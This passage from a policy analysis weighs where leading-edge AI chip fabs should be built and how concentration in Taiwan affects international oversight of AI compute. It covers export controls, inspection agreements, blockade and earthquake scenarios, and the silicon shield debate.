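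Fairness affects enforcement because a government that considers a rule illegitimate has less reason to search for smuggled chips or let inspectors into its data centres. Inspectors need that help even when there are few fabs.

It is less clear that more fabs would persuade more countries to join an agreement. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that accept oversight may import the best AI chips. Only five producers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that critics may object to the agreement, as they do to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing some countries a dangerous technology and denying it to others. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, might resent the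 limits.

Offering such countries a fab would give them income and a stake in the system. But it would also weaken the agreement's main reward, since a country that makes its own AI chips doesn't need permission to import them. A fab is also much harder to take back than an offer of chips, which producers can renew or withdraw with each generation.

Nuclear controls suggest that oversight is possible even with a fairly large number of producers. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control. Baker notes that nearly all countries have agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites for inspection. However, these controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons, so having many producers may be manageable but still risky.

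Countries could also share decisions about training runs without building fabs in more countries. Ansari describes a proposal under which certain training runs would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. Suppose five governments vote independently on whether to block a dangerous project, and each has a 90% chance of voting to block it. A majority will block it 99% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive block, a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. A majority vote is therefore more reliable than a single government's decision in both cases, regardless of how many countries make the chips.

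Ansari rates the technology for this kind of shared control as speculative. Sastry and colleagues also warn that if every party has a veto, any of them can block desirable projects as well as dangerous ones. The country with the fabs could also stop honouring the votes, so governments that distrust the current producers will probably still want fabs of their own.

### Where the new fabs go

The arguments on each side apply to some new fabs much more than to others. The table compares five cases, and its ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

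| Who gets the fabs | New governments that must agree | Harm to a worldwide restriction | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | None | Small | Less than today |
| US allies | One per country, usually aligned | Small to moderate | Good, if allies are willing to say no |
| Uncommitted countries | One per country | Large, unless inspections are agreed first | Good |
| A separate Chinese supply chain | China | Large | Good against American abuse, none against Chinese |
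| An AI developer in the United States | None | Moderate | None |

### The United States and its allies

American export law already covers the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so a fab in Arizona doesn't add another government that could refuse to cooperate with oversight. The argument for having few producers therefore gives little reason to object to the Arizona fab.

The concern about abuse is stronger. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) presents a model in which a country has a lot of power over another if it can disrupt a supply chain the other depends on heavily, while its own production is diversified. Cutting TSMC off from American technology would hurt the United States because Nvidia depends on Taiwan, but each new fab in the United States reduces that harm a little. The United States would therefore gain power over Taiwan, and over TSMC's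 customers elsewhere, even if its laws stayed the same.

Concentrating more production in the United States also makes oversight depend more on American politics. The US government has already loosened its 2022 restrictions on selling AI chips to China. If other countries rely on American fabs to enforce a safety agreement, they have to trust future presidents as well as the current one.

Fabs in allied countries require more coordination but also provide a check. Japan's government, for example, will be able to stop shipments of 3nm chips from TSMC's fab in Kumamoto. More production at Samsung would also give buyers an alternative to TSMC. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, think the United States is most likely to lose its power over global networks if its allies decide that it is abusing that power. Allies control some of the other hubs and could build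 alternatives. They don't always support American policy, and the Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking tools.

Of the five cases, allied fabs probably offer the most protection relative to the control lost. They do much less for fairness, because building a fab in another rich American ally gives Brazil or Indonesia no more say.

### Uncommitted countries

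Barnett's rule about equipment fits countries aligned with neither the United States nor China, such as India and the Gulf states. One of them could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where companies go to avoid regulation. Chip producers could threaten to withhold AI chips from a haven, but the threat would have little effect if the haven had its own supply.

The fairness argument is also strongest for these countries, because the present system gives them the least influence. The two arguments are compatible if a government that wants a fab signs an inspection agreement, and lets inspectors approve the counting rooms and camera positions, before ASML ships any machines.

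India's nuclear programme is a useful precedent for inspecting chip fabs. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 it gained access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology after agreeing to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection. A similar deal for chips would have to cover all of a country's leading-edge fabs, because one uninspected fab could make millions of AI chips a year.

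There is still time to set such conditions for logic dies, because neither India nor any Gulf country is building a leading-edge fab. Packaging is spreading sooner, to Singapore and Malaysia. The American companies Micron and Intel own the plants there, which gives the US government some control, but inspectors would still need permission from the host governments.

### A separate Chinese supply chain

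China is building its own supply of AI chips so that the United States can't cut it off. Farrell and Newman report that an American decision to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains appears to have made Beijing reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. China now makes about 3% of the world's AI computing power. By the reasoning in the IMF article, an increase to 10% would reduce American influence more than any similar gain afterwards, especially if China began exporting its chips in large numbers.

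An agreement between the United States and China would need China's consent either way, but a domestic supply chain for AI chips would change the bargaining. If China had to import the chips, other countries could enforce a limit by refusing to sell them. If it could make enough at home, they could only persuade it or threaten it in other ways. However, self-sufficiency might also make Chinese leaders more willing to sign, by easing their fear that Washington would use the agreement to cripple their industry. It is hard to judge which effect would be larger, but the loss of enforcement is more certain than the gain in trust.

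China also has chokepoints. It dominates gallium production, which scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's scale when applied to countries instead of companies, and graphite processing, which scores 8,649. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* allows for two countries to hold power over each other through completely separate parts of a supply network. That could help an agreement last, because each side could punish the other for breaking it. If each country had a fully separate supply chain, they would lose this deterrent. Sastry and colleagues list the loss of interdependence as one danger of driving China to build alone.

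Countries that worry about an American cutoff would benefit from a Chinese alternative. But China could also cut them off, and having two suppliers would protect them from abuse only while the United States and China remained rivals.

### Fabs owned by AI developers

A developer-owned fab in the United States, such as Elon Musk's planned Terafab, could remove one of the most useful checks on the number of chips, even though no additional government would be involved. Belfield suggests that a basic chip register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a register is easier to trust when chips are sold, because auditors can compare the seller's records with the buyer's. A developer that makes chips for its own data centres has no buyer, so inspectors would have to rely more on its suppliers' records and on physical counts.

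Export controls would do little to oversee chips that are both made and used in the United States, because they apply to goods and technology that go to foreigners. A chip that an American company makes in Texas and uses in Tennessee may never need an export licence. Washington would have to pass a domestic law or use emergency powers. Farrell and Newman found a similar problem with American internet companies, which the government had no legal means to use as a chokepoint even though they were on US soil.

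Passing that law might be difficult. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer and more powerful. A company that also owned a major fab could point to thousands of local jobs and to the military's need for domestic chips. The arguments for having more countries host fabs don't support this kind of fab, since it would give no other country a say and would give one company more power. The best time to require inspections is before production starts, while the company still needs permits, tax breaks and, in Terafab's case, another chipmaker's process.

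## Would less dependence on Taiwan make oversight more secure?

Taiwan makes most of the logic dies for AI chips and packages about 95% of the finished chips, so governments can monitor or restrict most of the supply through one island. A blockade, a war or a very large earthquake there could also stop most of that supply. Plants elsewhere would keep some chips coming and preserve some of the controls that depend on new chips, but they can't do much of this before about 2030.

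### The cost of a blockade or a war

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five possible futures for Taiwan and China, from war to reconciliation. It considers a further rise in tension the most likely, and a war or full blockade unlikely for now. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* and the Institute for Economics and Peace's site Vision of Humanity give other estimates.

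| Source | Blockade | War | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Over $2 trillion | No estimate | Yearly economic activity at risk |
| Vision of Humanity | $2.7 trillion | $10 trillion | Loss to the world economy |
| Bloomberg Economics | About $5.9 trillion | $10.6 trillion | World GDP lost in the first year |

Rhodium Group describes its figure as a minimum because it leaves out sanctions, fighting and most knock-on effects. The blockade figure from Bloomberg Economics is high partly because Bloomberg Economics assumes the blockade lasts a full year, although it expects a real one to end much sooner.

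A blockade would probably stop the fabs by cutting off their supplies, even if some chips could still get out. TSMC's monthly output of 3nm wafers weighs only about 20 tonnes, so one cargo plane could carry it. But Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, mostly by sea, and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas. Bloomberg Economics expects global chip inventories to run out within weeks, and says idle fabs could need months to resume exports.

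In a war, many of the military targets would be close to the fabs. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might not come to work. China would also be unlikely to get working fabs by capturing the island. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the United States and its allies would stop supplying the machines and materials the fabs need. Bloomberg Economics says Washington might extend its export controls to a Taiwan under Chinese control.

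These estimates don't cover earthquakes. In 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu for several days, but most production resumed within about two weeks. A similar earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan could do far more damage. If it destroyed many EUV machines, replacing them could take years, since ASML makes only several dozen a year. However, Taiwan, its customers and its suppliers would all want to repair the fabs quickly, which would not be true in a war.

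### How many AI chips would be missing?

Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips. The share of AI chips lost would be much larger, because nearly all of them go through Taiwanese packaging plants.

Chips already in data centres would keep working during an interruption in Taiwan. The world will make about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If output has grown 2.5-fold each year, the total made by the end of 2026 will be nearly 60 million. The table compares this stock with the production lost in three hypothetical interruptions. It assumes that production stays at the 2026 rate and that Taiwan handles 95% of AI chips made outside China.

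| Interruption | H100-equivalents not made | Compared with existing stock |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake stops half of Taiwan's production for three months | 4 million | 7% |
| A three-month blockade, then three months to restart | 16 million | 28% |
| A year with no production in Taiwan | 32 million | 55% |

Even the worst of these interruptions would leave AI companies with all the computing power they have now, but they would lose the growth they were counting on. Because chip production is rising fast, the same interruption in 2028 would prevent many more chips from being made.

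### What a shortage would do to oversight

The loss of supply is fairly well supported by evidence, but its effects on oversight are mostly inference.

| Effect | How certain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Very few new AI chips outside China | Estimate | Taiwan's share of packaging |
| Controls on new chips achieve less | Inference, very likely | There would be few new chips to control |
| Existing chips gain value | Inference, likely | Prices in today's shortage |
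| China makes a larger share of new chips | Inference, likely | Estimates of Chinese production |
| Governments put speed before inspection | Inference, uncertain | One recent precedent |

Export controls and chip registers work mainly by tracking chips as companies make and sell them. If companies were making few new chips, a government could no longer offer a steady supply as a reward for accepting inspections. Countries couldn't easily prepare for such a shortage, because leading AI chips are hard to stockpile, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out.

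Oversight would then depend on finding and monitoring the chips already in use. Ansari notes that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, but don't give them a way to do it. A chip register set up before the crisis would therefore become much more useful, while one started afterwards would miss almost all the chips already in use.

Existing chips would probably become more expensive. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that demand has already more than offset the price falls from greater efficiency. Higher prices would make smuggling more profitable and give owners a reason to hide chips that a government might seize. Smuggling is a problem even in normal times. In December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy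 Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

China makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 3% of world output. If Taiwan stopped production, countries other than China might finish 1.7 million a year, and China's share of new chips would rise to about 40%. If China also lost its supply of foreign memory chips, its share would be closer to 30%. But a year of Chinese production equals only about 2% of the chips that already exist.

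*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's lead in AI chips and give China a decisive advantage. A quick reversal is unlikely because Chinese fabs, at their present rate of production, would need about 50 years to match the existing stock of chips. Under Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, in which Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, they could match it in the early 2030s. The warning is therefore more plausible if Taiwan's chip production is interrupted for a very long time.

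A shortage would also strain export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung sell most of their HBM for chips that TSMC packages in Taiwan. If that packaging stopped, they would have surplus memory, and Chinese chipmakers would be among the few customers able to use it. South Korea would probably keep the controls during a war between the United States and China, but they would be harder to defend for a year after an earthquake.

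Governments might also drop inspections that slowed the remaining plants. The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in 2025 after carmakers ran short of chips. The pressure might be stronger with AI chips, which matter far more to armies than car chips do. Nexperia is only one case, though, and it didn't involve AI safety.

A chip shortage could help oversight by slowing the growth of computing power and giving governments time to agree on rules. But software would keep improving, and a shortage would not prevent the "software only intelligence explosion" that Barnett and Scher describe, in which AI speeds up AI research without more or better chips.

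### The silicon shield

Many people believe that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack. According to Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield". The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because doing so would damage its own economy, and that the United States would help Taiwan because it needs the chips.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war with the United States would reduce China's GDP by 11% in the first year, but nobody knows whether that prospect affects Beijing's decisions. China also didn't invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so the lack of an invasion since then is weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters one. American military power could explain why China didn't invade in either period.

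Defense Priorities considers the silicon shield a weak deterrent because China's leaders may accept enormous losses to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation. It also argues that a war with China would harm the United States much more than losing the chips would, so the chips are a poor reason to fight one.

Taiwan's chip production could encourage a Chinese attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that export controls have already cut China off from Taiwan's best AI chips. China therefore has less to lose from stopping production, and doing so could slow American AI development. An attack would slow it less as American fabs expand, so Beijing might prefer to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter more than chips in any decision to attack.

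Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* argues that once the American fabs are running, the United States could tolerate losing Taiwan's production and might be less willing to defend the island. If both arguments are right, building fabs in Arizona makes an attack more tempting before they open and American help less likely afterwards.

The Stimson Center is more hopeful, suggesting that joint investment could give the United States a larger interest in Taiwan's security. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, agrees that TSMC's investment could draw the United States closer to Taiwan, but considers that a danger because it could pull the United States into a war. Neither has strong evidence of how a president would act in a crisis.

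### The proposal to split production

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a 50-50 split. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) reports that he wanted American plants to make half of the chips the United States needs. Other reports describe the proposal as moving half of Taiwan's production, a much larger demand. If American buyers took 40% of the world's leading-edge chips, half of their needs would be 20% of world leading-edge output, while half of Taiwan's production is about 43%.

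Lutnick argued that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking would not help the United States protect the island, because the chips would be stuck there in a war. "You're going to put it on a plane?" he asked, in an interview quoted by Newsio. He suggested that Taiwan would get "some kind of security guarantee" in return, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025).

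Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that negotiators had not discussed the idea and that "we will not agree to such a condition" (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025)). Lutnick later spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and threatened 100% tariffs if that didn't happen, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). He still aims for half, and said on December 4, 2026, that American plants made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used when Trump took office, but that the share was heading for 40% and then 50%.

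Taiwan's government presents the American fabs as an addition to the industry at home. After TSMC added another $100 billion to its American plans in July 2026, the Cabinet promised to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The N-2 rule supports this by limiting what TSMC can make abroad. But Taiwanese leaders no longer rely on the silicon shield in public. President Lai Ching-te says American support for Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and a deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, says "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield." Domino Theory reports that most Taiwanese people still think moving production abroad weakens the shield.

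China's government objects to moving fabs out of Taiwan. A spokesman for its Taiwan Affairs Office said in January 2026 that Washington was using tariffs to "hollow out" Taiwan's best industries, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor. If Beijing thought the fabs were deterring it from attacking Taiwan, it should be pleased to see them leave. But the spokesman may have mainly wanted to turn Taiwanese voters against their government, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

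### Could Arizona carry on without Taiwan?

A foreign fab gives much less protection than its capacity suggests if it depends on Taiwan for everything else. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and its alliance with the United States, lists packaging, materials, substrates (the boards under the chips), suppliers and engineers among what remains largely in Taiwan. The timings below are rough estimates for TSMC's Arizona site.

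| What Arizona would lose | When it would matter |
|---|---|
| Packaging | Immediately for most AI chips, until plants open in 2028 and 2029 |
| Materials and substrates | Within weeks or months, as stocks ran out |
| Engineers in Taiwan | When a serious fault needed their help |
| Research in Hsinchu | Within a few years, when customers wanted a newer process |

The first two losses could stop Arizona's AI chips from reaching data centres, while the other two would mostly make the fab less efficient and then outdated. To keep a basic supply going, Arizona therefore needs a packaging plant and a large store of materials more urgently than TSMC's planned research centre.

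Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. By about then, plants outside Taiwan might package 25% of the world's AI chips, up from 5% today. That is a best case, because a few missing parts from Taiwan could stop production at those plants.

Some dangers would remain even if Taiwan lost all its importance. The war in Iran halted helium production in Qatar in 2026, removing about a third of the world's supply of a gas that every fab uses. Chinese companies also supply nearly all of the gallium and germanium that chipmakers need, according to the Stimson Center.

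### Easier to oversee until it fails

Concentration in Taiwan helps inspectors in every ordinary year and could leave them with little to inspect in a crisis. Whether a new plant elsewhere is worth it for oversight depends on five things, and this inequality gives a rough test:

p × r × L > q × M

Here *p* is the chance that Taiwan's production fails within ten years, *r* is the share of world supply that the new plant would save, and *L* is the damage to oversight if all supply stopped. On the other side, *q* is the chance that the plant's host government refuses to cooperate with oversight, and *M* is the damage if it refuses.

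*Superintelligence Strategy* says many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in double digits, so 10% is a reasonable value for *p*. Suppose new plants save 20% of supply and their hosts have a 10% chance of refusing. The plants then improve oversight only if losing Taiwan would be more than five times as harmful as a refusal. Plants in the United States pass this test easily because the chance of refusal, *q*, is close to zero, at least for rules that Washington supports, since American law already covers TSMC's AI chips.

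The case for a small plant in a less cooperative country is much weaker. If the plant saved only 2% of supply, losing Taiwan would have to be 50 times as harmful as the host refusing inspections for the plant's benefit to match its risk. Even a plant that small could equip several dangerous projects if its host turned inspectors away.

Better evidence could replace these guesses. TSMC could test how long its Arizona site can make and package AI chips without any shipments from Taiwan. The new plants would offer real protection if the site could keep going for a year, but very little if it could last only six weeks. The United States could also ask Japan to accept inspectors at the second Kumamoto fab before it opens in 2028. A refusal from such a close ally would suggest that *q* is higher than 10% almost everywhere else.

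Evidence about China's intentions will be harder to get. If Chinese military pressure rose as each Arizona plant neared completion and fell once it opened, that would support the idea of a closing window. But elections and arms sales also affect that pressure, and there would be too few plants to separate the causes. The next serious chip shortage may show more about how governments would behave, because officials will have to choose between keeping export checks and shipping chips faster.
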